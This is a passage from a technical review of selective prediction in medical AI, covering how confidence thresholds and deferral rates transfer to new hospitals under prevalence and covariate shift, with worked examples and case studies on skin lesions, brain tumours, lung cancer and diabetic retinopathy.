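Averaging over several sites can produce the same kind of coincidence. If two hospitals of equal size have coverages of 65% and 95%, their joint coverage is 80%, though neither hospital is close to that. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports an example involving the label coverage of prediction sets. The study predicted deaths in intensive care and calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement.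 When the test hospitals were pooled, separate calibration brought label coverage closer to its target for all three models. When each hospital was assessed separately, the improvement was smaller for all three, and one model did worse than with ordinary calibration. For the other two models, most of the shrinkage came from errors that had cancelled in the pooled data, with label coverage too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

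### When the disease is rarer

Suppose that software developed where 20% of patients have a disease accurately estimates one patient's chance of having it at 0.80. The software is then used in a screening programme where the prevalence is 5%. Under prevalence shift, photographs of diseased patients look the same as before, as do those of healthy patients, but a smaller share of patients have the disease. A finding that used to come from a diseased patient four times out of five therefore comes from a healthy patient more often than before.

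Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability. If the prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a stated probability $p$ should become

$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}.$$

Here, that is

$$p' = \frac{0.80 \times 0.25}{0.80 \times 0.25 + 0.20 \times 1.1875} = \frac{0.2}{0.4375} \approx 0.46.$$

The software still reports a confidence of 0.80, so its positive answer still passes any threshold up to 0.80, but such answers are now right only about half the time.

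Negative answers become more reliable. If a patient's stated chance of disease is 5%, it should now be 1.1%. In an example with 1,000 patients at each site, the software accepts only cases with a stated chance of disease of 80%, which it labels "diseased", or 5%, which it labels "healthy".

| | Source site, 20% diseased | New site, 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "diseased" | 80, of which 16 wrong (20%) | 35, of which 19 wrong (54%) |
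| Answered "healthy" | 640, of which 32 wrong (5%) | 730, of which 8 wrong (1.1%) |
| Deferred | 280 | 235 |
| Coverage | 72% | 76.5% |
| Selective risk | 6.7% | 3.5% |

At the new site, more than half the people the software labels diseased are healthy, even though it does better on the two usual measures. Its coverage is higher, and its selective risk is about half what it was at the first site. Selective risk counts errors among "diseased" and "healthy" answers together. At a low prevalence nearly all the answers are "healthy", so errors among the few "diseased" answers have little effect on it.

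Prevalence shift changes coverage in a predictable way, because acceptance rates within each class stay the same. The software accepts 48% of diseased patients and 78% of healthy ones at both sites. In general, if $a_1$ and $a_0$ are these two rates at the source and $a_1'$ and $a_0'$ are the rates at the new site, the change in coverage is

$$\phi' - \phi = (\pi' - \pi)(a_1 - a_0) + \pi'(a_1' - a_1) + (1-\pi')(a_0' - a_0).$$

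The first term comes from the change in prevalence, and the other two from changes in patients' scores within each class. This applies Debeaupuis's division to coverage. In the example, only the first term is nonzero, and it equals $(-0.15) \times (-0.30)$, or 4.5 percentage points. If the software accepted both classes equally often, a change in prevalence would not affect its coverage but could still change its error rate.

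When a disease becomes more common, negative answers become less reliable. Suppose a screening programme with 5% prevalence photographs a patient's eye and the picture is completely black. The picture contains no information, so a well-calibrated classifier gives the patient a 5% chance of disease, the same as the prevalence. Its confidence in "healthy" is therefore 95%, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.95. At a referral hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, the same answer is wrong one time in five.

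These calculations require the prevalence in the source data as well as the new one, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out. Developers often train on data with equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, in which case $\pi$ is 50% even if the development hospital's prevalence was 20%. If the stated 0.80 was accurate for such a balanced set, it should become 0.17 at a prevalence of 5%, instead of 0.46. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, also caution that the reasoning leaves out changes in scanners and in how the disease manifests itself. (In their simulations on 30 medical imaging tasks, calibration generally worsened as the class proportions moved further from those in development.)

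### An upper limit on selective risk

Under covariate shift, one useful property can survive any change in the mix of patients. It requires a strong condition, which is that the confidence score equals the true chance of a correct answer for every input:

$$\kappa(x) = \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid x\big) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Rabanser and Papernot call the right-hand side the "correctness posterior", and selective accuracy is its average over the accepted cases. Because covariate shift leaves the label probabilities of each input alone, the equation is still true at the new site. Every accepted case has a score of at least $\theta$, so its chance of error is at most $1-\theta$, and so is the average of those chances:

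$$R_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{new}}\big[1 - \kappa(x) \mid \kappa(x) \ge \theta\big] \le 1 - \theta.$$

If the score is never too high on any accepted input, a threshold of 0.80 keeps selective risk at or below 20% at any site, however hard its cases are. If the score is at most 3 percentage points too high, the limit is 23%.

The clinic with 80% easy cases has a selective risk of 3.3%, which could rise sixfold before reaching the 20% limit. An operator who wants no more than 5% errors under any covariate shift needs a threshold of 0.95, which may leave few cases to answer. A threshold chosen for a target coverage is a percentile of the confidence scores, so the error limit it gives may be too high to be useful.

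Coverage has no such limit. If every patient at a new hospital had a true 0.79 chance of getting a correct answer, a threshold of 0.80 would defer them all. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to guarantees on the error rate alone.

The condition also has to hold for the inputs that the new site will see. Van Amsterdam's theorem on calibration under covariate shift assumes that every kind of patient at the new site also occurs at the source. If the source site photographed only adults, scores that were perfect for all its patients could still be wrong for children.

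A change in the label probabilities for a given input is also easy to mistake for covariate shift, because the input $x$ includes only what the software receives. Suppose that software estimates the risk of heart disease from age and blood pressure, and patients at a new hospital smoke more. A patient there is more likely to have heart disease than a patient of the same age and blood pressure at the original hospital, but the software receives the same input for both. The label probabilities for that input have changed, so the limit no longer applies. If the software also received smoking history, and that accounted for the difference, this would be covariate shift.

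Referral can have the same effect. A family doctor sends a patient to hospital partly because of things that aren't recorded, such as how ill the patient looks. Referred patients may therefore be sicker than others with the same recorded findings.

The limit also fails under prevalence shift. In the black photograph example, the score was accurate for every input at the source, so a threshold of 0.95 would limit the error rate to 5% under covariate shift. But at the referral hospital, 20% of such answers were wrong.

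### When one score averages two groups

Ordinary calibration is weaker than the condition in the last argument, because it allows cases with the same score to include groups with very different accuracies, like the sharp and blurred lung scans described earlier.

Suppose the software gives a score of 0.9 to all its accepted patients. It is right for 95% of those under 65 and 85% of those over 65, and the source site has equal numbers of each. The score is then perfectly calibrated at the source, and selective risk at a threshold of 0.9 is 10%.

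| Accepted patients under 65 | Stated accuracy | Actual accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 6% |
| 50% (source site) | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% | 14% |
| None | 90% | 85% | 15% |

At a hospital where 90% of the accepted patients are over 65, selective risk is 14%, above the 10% that the threshold appears to guarantee. This can be a pure covariate shift, because only the age mix has changed and each patient has the same chance of a correct answer as before.

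If the software accepts both age groups equally often, this change does not affect coverage or the distribution of scores above the threshold. The first two premises therefore hold, and the third fails. The hospital could not detect this by comparing scores between the sites, so it would need labels. 100 labelled answers would be too few, because a rise from 10% to 14% could easily be mistaken for chance.

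A model that is calibrated only on average over all cases with the same score can lose that calibration when the distribution of its inputs changes, as the age example shows. Van Amsterdam defines perfect calibration as this kind of average, which is the usual definition, and writes that a perfectly calibrated model remains so after such a change. But his proof relies on the stated probability being right for every input. His main text does add that average calibration will generally change if the model's errors depend on the input.

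Developers can't verify the stronger condition directly, since each patient has only one outcome. *Multicalibration*, a condition between the two, requires a score to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups as well as overall. In the example, a multicalibrated score would be 0.95 for patients under 65 and 0.85 for those over 65. A threshold of 0.9 would then defer the older group, and the error rate among accepted patients would be 5% at every site in the table with any younger patients. Coverage would be lower at sites with more older patients.

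The groups have to match the way in which the sites differ. With $w(x)$ again as the number of times more common an input is at the new site, the calibration gap at score $s$ is

$$E_{\text{new}}[c - s \mid \kappa(x) = s] = \frac{E_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,(c - s) \mid \kappa(x) = s]}{E_{\text{source}}[w(x) \mid \kappa(x) = s]},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only the age mix changes, $w(x)$ is constant within each age group. When the share of younger patients falls from 50% to 10%, it is 0.2 for them and 1.8 for the older patients. If the score is calibrated within both groups, each contributes zero to the numerator, and the gap stays at zero for any mix of ages.

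This is a simple case of a more general result. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) cites earlier work showing that a multicalibrated predictor remains calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of groups is large enough. In *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the requirement is that some function in the collection approximates $w(x)$ well.

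A developer usually doesn't know $w(x)$ for hospitals that haven't bought the software yet, so has to guess which features will differ. Each extra group also needs labelled data, about 860 accepted cases to measure a 10% error rate to within 2 percentage points. Twenty groups that don't overlap would need more than 17,000. A difference between hospitals that none of the groups captures, such as the make of camera, could still raise the error rate without changing any scores.

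## What frozen thresholds have done at new sites

Only a test can show how often real sites meet the conditions for a threshold to transfer, and few researchers have run one.

Five other studies, on chest pain, skin lesions, brain tumours, lung tumours and videos, applied a frozen threshold, as Kutlu and colleagues did in their liver-scan test. Only the chest-pain and skin-lesion studies set their thresholds for a target coverage. The other three chose theirs for a different purpose, so their coverage can't be compared with a target, but most of their results can still be compared with those at the source.

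### Thresholds set for a target coverage

Garcia, Kitzmiller and colleagues (2024), in *Selective classification with machine learning uncertainty estimates improves ACS prediction*, built an ensemble of ten decision-tree models to predict whether ambulance patients with chest pain had acute coronary syndrome (ACS), a sudden blockage or reduction of the heart's blood supply. The ensemble used 23 facts available in the ambulance, such as age, symptoms, medical history and the crew's reading of the electrocardiogram. The researchers ranked patients by the entropy of the averaged probabilities and aimed to make predictions for 80% of them.

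All the patients went to one hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina. The training data and thresholds came from the 1,756 patients who came before June 2016, and the test used the 1,127 who came later. It therefore tests the thresholds over time at one hospital, although the preprint calls the later patients "external".

The later patients had ACS slightly less often than the earlier ones (18% against 20%) but had high blood pressure more often (71% against 53%). The share with previous bypass surgery rose from 9% to 15%. The share with a previous procedure to open a coronary artery fell from 7% to under 1%, a drop so abrupt that it probably reflects a change in record-keeping rather than in the patients.

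With the frozen thresholds, an average of 75% of the later patients received an answer, and about 5% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 4% for held-out patients from the earlier period. The error rate among positive answers rose more, from 13% to 19%, though both figures have wide margins of error.

The 5-point shortfall in coverage is rather large to be chance alone. Garcia and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with different splits, basing each threshold on only about 140 patients. With so few patients, coverage has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, so 75% coverage from a single threshold would be unremarkable. But the reported 75% is an average over five thresholds that came from largely different patients. If the five were independent, their average coverage would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, including the chance variation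 in which patients came after June 2016.

Part of the shortfall was already present in the earlier period, when the models answered 78% of held-out patients at the same thresholds. The 140 patients also helped to choose the models' settings, which may have made the models a little too confident on them. That leaves 3 points that the change of period might explain. Both groups had the same thresholds, so the only chance variation in this difference comes from the choice of test patients. Its standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so the evidence that coverage declined over time is weak. Three other kinds of model answered 76%, 79% and 80% of the later patients. None exceeded the target, but they were tested on the same patients, so their results aren't independent evidence of a decline.

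Chance can't explain the results of moving a skin-lesion classifier to smartphone photographs. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) used 11,259 source images, mostly taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Their network sorts lesions into melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis. They trained it five times, each time setting the thresholds on about 1,100 held-out source images and applying them to 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil.

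Their score combined the network's confidence, its entropy, a measure based on its raw outputs, and the size of a conformal prediction set. The main target coverage was 35%, and they repeated the test at four others.

| Target coverage | Coverage, source | Selective risk, source | Coverage, phones | Selective risk, phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.9% | 1.8% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| 35% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 7.0% |
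| 45% | 44.8% | 3.1% | 19.7% | 8.5% |
| 55% | 55.4% | 4.0% | 28.9% | 11.0% |
| 65% | 60.9% | 4.8% | 34.3% | 12.7% |

At every target, the network answered far fewer phone images than source images, and its answers on the phone images were wrong 2.6 to 3.4 times as often. At the 35% target, it answered about 158 phone images and got about 11 wrong, so the 95% interval for its selective risk is roughly 4% to 12%, all of it well above the 2.1% at the source.

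The table also shows how much the extra deferrals reduced risk. Answering about a third of the source images carried a selective risk of 2.1%. To answer about a third of the phone images, an operator would have to use the threshold for the 65% target, which carried a risk of 12.7%. The frozen 35% threshold avoided about half of that increase by deferring most of the phone images that the 65% threshold would have answered.

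Ordinary moles made up 70% of the source images and 18% of the phone images, while basal cell carcinoma went from 5% to 61%. When Shakir and colleagues drew samples with equal numbers of each class from both sets, the gap in F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, here averaged over the classes) shrank from 19 points to 15. Class proportions therefore explain only part of the decline, at least when the network classifies every image. The cameras also differed, and so did the labels, because the largest source dataset defines benign keratosis more broadly than the Brazilian one.

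The threshold transferred worse when the highest probability was the only score. Coverage fell from 35% at the source to 7% on the phone images, and selective risk rose from 1.9% to 14.3%, twice the combined score's risk on the same images. At the source, the highest probability alone had given slightly higher coverage and lower risk than the combined score, so an operator comparing the two on source data would have had no reason to choose the combined score.

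Retraining the network also changed coverage. Across the five versions, coverage on the same phone images averaged 11.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A clinic installs one version, so its coverage could easily be 7% or 16%.

### Cut-offs chosen for other purposes

*Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, Hetairos, that uses a microscope slide of a brain or spinal cord tumour to assign it to one of 102 subtypes. Laboratories normally tell these subtypes apart by testing the tumour's DNA for methylation, a pattern of chemical marks. Jin and colleagues trained Hetairos on slides from Heidelberg and counted a prediction as "high confidence" if its probability was above 0.5.

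| Slides | Number | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg, held out | 1,102 | 70% | 12% |
| Nine outside cohorts | 1,796 | 55% | 13% |
| EBRAINS brain-tumour atlas | 3,110 | 50% | 14% |
| Heidelberg, August 2024 to June 2025 | 210 | 63% | 10% |

On the nine outside cohorts, accuracy over all slides was 68%, down from 75% in Heidelberg. But accuracy barely changed among accepted predictions (87%, against 88% in Heidelberg) or low-confidence ones (45% against 46%). Nearly all of the overall drop came from a larger share of slides falling below the threshold. These cohorts had more hard cases, and those cases received low confidence scores.

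These pooled results are weak evidence about any one hospital. University College London and The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection, supplied 71% of the slides, and the three smallest cohorts had 30, 30 and 63. Jin and colleagues report that confidence dropped by a similar amount across the cohorts, but a cohort of 30 slides with coverage near 55% has only about 16 accepted predictions, too few to measure an error rate.

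EBRAINS had no methylation results, so Jin and colleagues compared the predictions with pathologists' written diagnoses, and some of the 14% counted as errors may be disagreements about the label. The later Heidelberg cases came from the hospital where the program was developed, but they included only those that needed molecular testing, which could explain why coverage was below 70%. The program gave 13 wrong answers in 133 there, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%.

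All these error rates also depend on which tumours were included. The Heidelberg validation set and the outside cohorts with methylation data included only tumours to which the methylation test gave a clear class. This excluded about a quarter of the slides in those outside cohorts. The later Heidelberg group kept the unclear tumours, and there Hetairos was wrong on 6 of the 106 accepted cases with a clear methylation result and 7 of the 27 without one. The comparison between Heidelberg and the outside cohorts is still fair, since both left out the unclear tumours, but a hospital that runs the software on every tumour should probably expect more errors than the table shows.

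Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, chose their threshold by its power to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Their networks distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and the uncertainty score is the spread of 30 Monte Carlo dropout passes. They criticised earlier pathology studies for picking thresholds by hand after seeing how uncertain the validation cases were. Their own method uses only training data and maximises *Youden's index*:

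$$J = (\text{share of wrong predictions deferred}) + (\text{share of right predictions accepted}) - 1.$$

This formula does not include coverage, which varied widely even on the source data. Across all the cross-validation experiments with TCGA slides, the thresholds accepted 82% of predictions on average, but individual experiments ranged from 44% to 100%.

They then tested the networks on 416 patients from CPTAC, a collection from several institutions, and 186 from the Mayo Clinic. Depending on the number of training slides, the thresholds accepted 66% to 100% of the CPTAC patients and 71% to 95% of the Mayo patients. The network trained on all 941 slides was wrong on 2.5% of the CPTAC patients it accepted and on none at Mayo. An ordinary network that answered everyone was wrong on 14.7% and 5.9%. (With between 132 and 176 accepted patients at Mayo, a clean record is still compatible with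 a true error rate of about 2%.)

A harder test gave the network, which was trained only on lung slides, 3,156 slides of the same two types of cancer in other organs, such as the breast, colon and cervix. It accepted 61% of the slides and was wrong on about 3.7% of those it accepted. Nearly all the errors were on adenocarcinomas. An ordinary network without a threshold got 24% of the adenocarcinomas wrong, so the threshold deferred many of the cases it should have deferred.

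In experiments using only TCGA data, the method's accepted predictions were no better than those of ordinary networks when one class outnumbered the other ten to one. This could be a serious limitation for screening, where disease is usually rare. But even the largest unbalanced dataset had only 26 slides from the rarer class for both training and setting the threshold, so Dolezal and colleagues can't tell whether the imbalance or the small number of slides caused this.

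In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed only the evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that takes images and text, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer. It first saw 15 to 18 frames from each video, then only 6. Ortiz picked a threshold of 0.71 after trying 25 values on the questions with all their frames. (The choice was coarser than it sounds, because the model used only a few confidence values. Moving the threshold from 0.63 to 0.71 cut coverage from 88% to 64%.)

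With two thirds of the frames removed, coverage at this threshold fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and selective risk went from 9.4% to 9.3%. Ortiz reads this as a failure of confidence, arguing that the model's median confidence, which was still 0.9, should have dropped much further.

That criticism seems too harsh for this score. Confidence should match the chance that an answer is right, and accuracy over all answers fell only from 76% to 73%. Six frames were evidently enough for most of the questions, and Ortiz acknowledges that frames are often redundant. Accepted answers had an average confidence of about 0.93 and an accuracy of 91%, both almost the same as before.

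The criticism applies more strongly to Ortiz's second score, which was based on the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, but the average top probability fell by only 1 point.

### Does the error rate hold better than coverage?

| Study | New cases | Basis of the threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Main change |
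|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Later patients, same hospital | 80% coverage | 78% → 75% | 4% → 5% | More high blood pressure, slightly less ACS |
| Shakir and colleagues | Smartphone photographs | 35% coverage | 32% → 12% | 2.1% → 7.0% | Different cameras, far fewer moles |
| Jin and colleagues | Nine outside cohorts | Probability above 0.5 | 70% → 55% | 12% → 13% | Different centres and mix of tumours |
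| Dolezal and colleagues | Same cancers, other organs | Youden's index | 82% → 61% | 3.7% at the new site | Different organs |
| Ortiz | Same questions, fewer frames | Chosen after a sweep | 64% → 54% | 9.4% → 9.3% | About two thirds of frames removed |

(The 82% for Dolezal and colleagues is an average over many networks, while the 61% comes from one. They describe accuracy at the source by how well the scores separate the two cancers, which isn't comparable with an error rate.)

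In the chest-pain, brain-tumour and video studies, selective risk moved by about one percentage point or less while coverage fell by 3 to 15 points. A frozen threshold could keep the error rate steady while coverage falls if most of the harder cases score below the threshold.

Low coverage at a new site does not ensure that the remaining answers are safe. In the skin study, the threshold deferred most of the images it would have accepted at the source, and the remaining answers were still wrong more than three times as often.

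Whether coverage or selective risk held up better also depends on the units. On the phone images, coverage fell by 21 percentage points and selective risk rose by only 5, but coverage fell by a factor of 2.8 and selective risk rose by a factor of 3.3. An error rate that starts near 2% can triple without rising many points. The clinic would release about 8 wrong answers per 1,000 phone images, compared with about 7 at the source, but each patient who received an answer would face a much higher risk that it was wrong.

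In the video test, the model gave 18 wrong answers among 191 accepted ones (9.4%) with all the frames, and 15 among 161 (9.3%) with six frames. These counts are too small to rule out a true rise or fall of several percentage points in the error rate. The overall rate was also steady despite opposite changes in the three types of question.

| Type of question | Coverage | Wrong answers, all frames | Wrong answers, six frames |
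|---|---|---|---|
| What the video shows | 81% → 81% | 6 of 81 | 11 of 81 |
| The order of events | 53% → 40% | 9 of 53 | 3 of 40 |
| Why or how something happened | 57% → 40% | 3 of 57 | 1 of 40 |

For questions about the order or cause of events, coverage fell and the accepted answers became more accurate. For descriptive questions (about what the video shows), coverage didn't change and the error rate rose from 7% to 14%. That increase is five errors and could be due to chance. If it is real, the error rate of a service that received only descriptive questions would nearly double, with no change in coverage to indicate it. The overall error rate stayed near 9% partly because Ortiz had chosen equal numbers of each type.

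Selective publication could make the error rate look steadier than it is. Developers who test their own system at a new site have a good reason to publish if the accepted answers stay accurate. They can present a fall in coverage as sensible caution, but a threefold rise in errors would spoil the result. The three papers that recommend their own method (on chest pain, brain tumours and lung tumours) all report accurate answers on the new cases. Shakir and colleagues, who reported the large rise in errors, set out to audit what happens when a classifier moves to another device. Ortiz is an exception to this pattern, because the paper is critical of confidence thresholds even though the error rate held.

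Five papers are too few to measure such a bias, and they differ in many other ways. The skin study also had the most extreme change in class proportions, which may matter more than the study's purpose. Still, three steady error rates out of four are not a sound estimate of how often thresholds transfer.

Coverage fell in all five comparisons, but it doesn't always fall. Two of the three liver-scan networks answered more new cases than planned, as did both methods on Pugnana and Ruggieri's largest loan dataset.

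### Cases with no right answer

A new site may also send cases that belong to none of the software's classes. Dolezal and colleagues tested this with 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs that were neither adenocarcinomas nor squamous cell carcinomas. Their network could only choose between those two classes, so deferral was the only correct response. It deferred 78.5% of the slides and misclassified the other 862 (21.5%), calling 412 squamous and 450 adenocarcinoma.

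The threshold had done far better on artificial slides that a second network had generated to look halfway between the two lung cancers, accepting at most 0.8% of them. But in that experiment, Dolezal and colleagues had put such slides into the training data with random labels, so the network could have learned that their appearance didn't determine the label. It had no similar training for the other tumours.

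Even a few of these cases could noticeably raise the error rate. Suppose a laboratory sends the software 1,000 slides of the two lung cancers, and the software accepts 80% of them and is wrong on 2.5% of those it accepts. If 50 of the slides were instead other tumours, and the software accepted 21.5% of them, it would give about 30 wrong answers instead of 20. Selective risk would rise from 2.5% to 3.9%, while coverage would fall only from 80% to 77%, which the laboratory could easily attribute to chance.

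## When confident predictions are wrong at the new site

In the skin-lesion test, a stricter threshold still helped on the phone images, lowering selective risk from 12.7% at 34% coverage to 6.2% at 8% coverage. A stricter threshold helps as long as the confidence score ranks most errors low. If the score no longer does this at a new site, a *ranking failure* has occurred, and deferring more cases can raise the error rate among the accepted answers.

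Suppose a classifier is wrong on three of ten photographs, the ones it ranks 1st, 2nd and 6th by confidence. Its selective risk is 30% if it answers every case, 50% at 60% coverage and 100% at 20% coverage. No threshold gives a lower risk than answering every case, so replacing the old threshold with a new one doesn't help the clinic.

### Retinopathy models moved from the United States to India

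In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested selective prediction in a new country using two public collections of retinal photographs. The task is to detect moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The networks are trained on 35,126 photographs taken in the United States and tested on 2,929 photographs from India, which are noisier and came from different equipment. At each deferral rate, the researchers rank the test photographs by uncertainty, defer the most uncertain ones and assess the rest, so the test does not use a frozen threshold.

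Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, used this benchmark to study how performance changes as more cases are deferred. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased photograph gets a higher predicted chance of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. When a standard network answered every case, its AUROC was 0.94 on the Indian photographs and 0.87 on the American ones, so a validation study without deferral would have found little to worry about. But on the Indian photographs, AUROC fell to 0.91 with half the cases deferred and to 0.82 with 70% deferred. On the American photographs, it rose with deferral, as it should.

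A falling AUROC doesn't prove that the accepted answers are getting worse, because AUROC also depends on which cases remain. In an invented example with 100 photographs, the network defers every case with confidence below 0.90.

| Photographs | Stated chance of disease | Answer | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 diseased | 0.99 | Right | Yes |
| 5 diseased | 0.60 | Right | No |
| 40 healthy | 0.30 | Right | No |
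| 5 healthy | 0.70 | Wrong | No |
| 3 healthy | 0.05 | Right | Yes |
| 2 healthy | 0.995 | Wrong | Yes |

Deferral reduces the error rate from 7% to 4%, but the AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.60 because deferral removes most of the healthy photographs that the network ranked correctly, and two of the five that remain have the highest scores of all. The lower AUROC points to a real problem, since 40% of the healthy patients who get an answer are told they have the disease, compared with 14% if everyone gets one. But an operator who wants fewer wrong answers is still better off deferring.

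Srivastava and colleagues also measured accuracy on the Indian photographs. It didn't rise steadily with deferral either, though the failure was milder than for AUROC. They averaged accuracy over deferral rates from 0 to 95%. (They call this average AURC, but it isn't the AURC described earlier.)

| | Error rate, every case answered | Average error rate over deferral rates | Average with a perfect ranking |
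|---|---|---|---|
| American photographs | 11% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Indian photographs | 14% | 10% | 1.1% |

The last column is calculated with the perfect-ranking formula given earlier. On average, deferral cut the error rate by more than half on the American photographs, but by little more than a quarter on the Indian ones. The average distance from a perfect ranking was about 4 percentage points for the American photographs and 9 for the Indian ones.

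### Healthy eyes confidently called diseased

On the Indian photographs, the network's confidence was usually low when it missed a diseased eye, so deferral caught the mistake. But its confidence was often high when it called a healthy eye diseased. It labeled some healthy eyes "diseased" with more confidence than it labeled any healthy eye "healthy".

A simulation by Srivastava and colleagues shows how confidence can become lopsided between classes while the AUROC stays high. Each case had two correlated features, one that differed between the classes and one that differed between the sites. A classifier trained at the first site used both, because the site feature helped to correct for chance variation in the class feature. At the second site, the change in the site feature shifted every case's output by the same amount, which left one class close to the decision boundary and the other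 far from it. The shift didn't change the order of the outputs, so the AUROC over all cases was unaffected. But confidence depends on distance from the boundary, so the classifier deferred typical members of the class near the boundary and was overconfident about the other class.

Another invented example shows how this can make a stricter threshold harmful. A network has answered 400 photographs at a new site, each with a confidence of at least 0.80.

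| Answer | Confidence | Photographs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diseased" | Above 0.95 | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| "Diseased" | 0.80 to 0.95 | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| "Healthy" | Above 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| "Healthy" | 0.80 to 0.95 | 230 | 5 (2%) |

For each type of answer, higher confidence still means fewer errors. But raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the overall error rate from 8.8% (35 of 400) to 12.5% (15 of 120). The stricter threshold removes nearly all the "healthy" answers, which were more reliable, and keeps most of the "diseased" answers.

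### Why Bayesian uncertainty and robust pretraining did not help

Bayesian methods treat the network's parameters as uncertain and average the predictions of many possible networks. Band and colleagues split the resulting uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(E[p]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E\big[H(p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $p$ is one network's list of class probabilities, $H$ is entropy and $E$ averages over the networks. The *aleatoric* part is the uncertainty within each network's predictions, for example because a photograph is blurred. The *epistemic* part $I$ measures how much the networks' predictions differ. Ideally, they will differ on photographs unlike those in the training data, so that the system defers them.

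Srivastava and colleagues tried this with Monte Carlo dropout, averaging five passes through the network for each photograph. The AUROC on the Indian photographs was 0.96 at full coverage but dropped steeply once more than 10% of cases were deferred. Deferral still had some benefit, since the error rate averaged 7% across deferral rates, compared with 11% at full coverage. Other Bayesian methods also failed, to varying degrees.

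Neither part of the total entropy can be negative, so the total is low only if each pass is confident and the passes agree. This must have happened on the confident false alarms. If all five passes give a healthy eye a 97% chance of disease, the total entropy is 0.13 nats and the epistemic part is zero, so averaging the passes doesn't reveal the mistake.

They also tested REMEDIS, a training method designed for medical images from new sources. Their version starts with a network trained on ordinary photographs, then trains it to recognise altered copies of the same image (*contrastive learning*), using unlabelled American and Indian retinal photographs. The last step is training on labelled American photographs. The AUROC was 0.95 with no deferral, but its average over deferral rates was 0.82, even lower than the standard network's 0.86.

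Contrastive learning had moved the American and Indian photographs further apart in the network's internal representation. Using two summary features, a simple classifier could tell which country a photograph came from 63% of the time before this step and 74% of the time afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues think this happened because the training has no information about disease, so the network may group photographs by properties such as contrast and resolution. Adding Monte Carlo dropout to REMEDIS didn't solve the problem either.

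### Two remedies that worked

*Split referral* ranks the "healthy" and "diseased" answers separately and defers the same share of each. In the example with 400 photographs, accepting 30% of each type keeps 45 "diseased" and 75 "healthy" answers. About 8 of these 120 (6.6%) would be wrong, compared with 12.5% for a single threshold that accepts the same number.

There is a simple proof that split referral prevents the reversal under one condition. Let $K_0$ and $K_1$ be the numbers of cases that the network calls healthy and diseased. Let $P_0(c)$ and $P_1(c)$ be the shares of correct answers among the accepted cases of each type at coverage $c$. Because the method accepts the same share of both types, the overall accuracy is

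$$\frac{K_0 P_0(c) + K_1 P_1(c)}{K_0 + K_1},$$

with weights that don't depend on coverage. If the true chance of disease rises with the network's score, both $P_0$ and $P_1$ increase as coverage falls, so their weighted average does too. The scores can be badly calibrated as long as they rise with the true chance, which they did for every model in the study.

Split referral can be wasteful because it defers as many reliable answers as unreliable ones. In the example, a clinic that knew the error rates could accept all 250 "healthy" answers, with only five errors, and defer every "diseased" one. The clinic would need labelled cases to learn those rates, while split referral requires only the network's outputs on the new site's photographs.

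*Domain-adversarial training* changes the network itself. A second network learns to predict which country a photograph came from, using the main network's internal features. The main network learns to detect disease while making that prediction as hard as possible, which pushes it towards signs of disease that look the same in both countries. Training requires photographs from the new site, but no labels for them. Here it used 733 Indian photographs, separate from the test set.

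The comparison below uses a vision transformer, a newer type of image network than the one in the first experiment.

| Method | Error rate, every case answered | Average error rate over deferral rates | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.2% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.9% | 7.0% | 0.87 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 11.4% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
| Split referral | 12.2% | 5.6% | 0.96 |
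| Domain-adversarial training | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0.98 |

Domain-adversarial training halved the average error rate but hardly changed the error rate at full coverage, so almost all of its benefit came from a better ranking. It slightly raised the average error rate on the American photographs, from 4.2% to 4.8%. Split referral cut the average error rate on the Indian photographs by a third without retraining.

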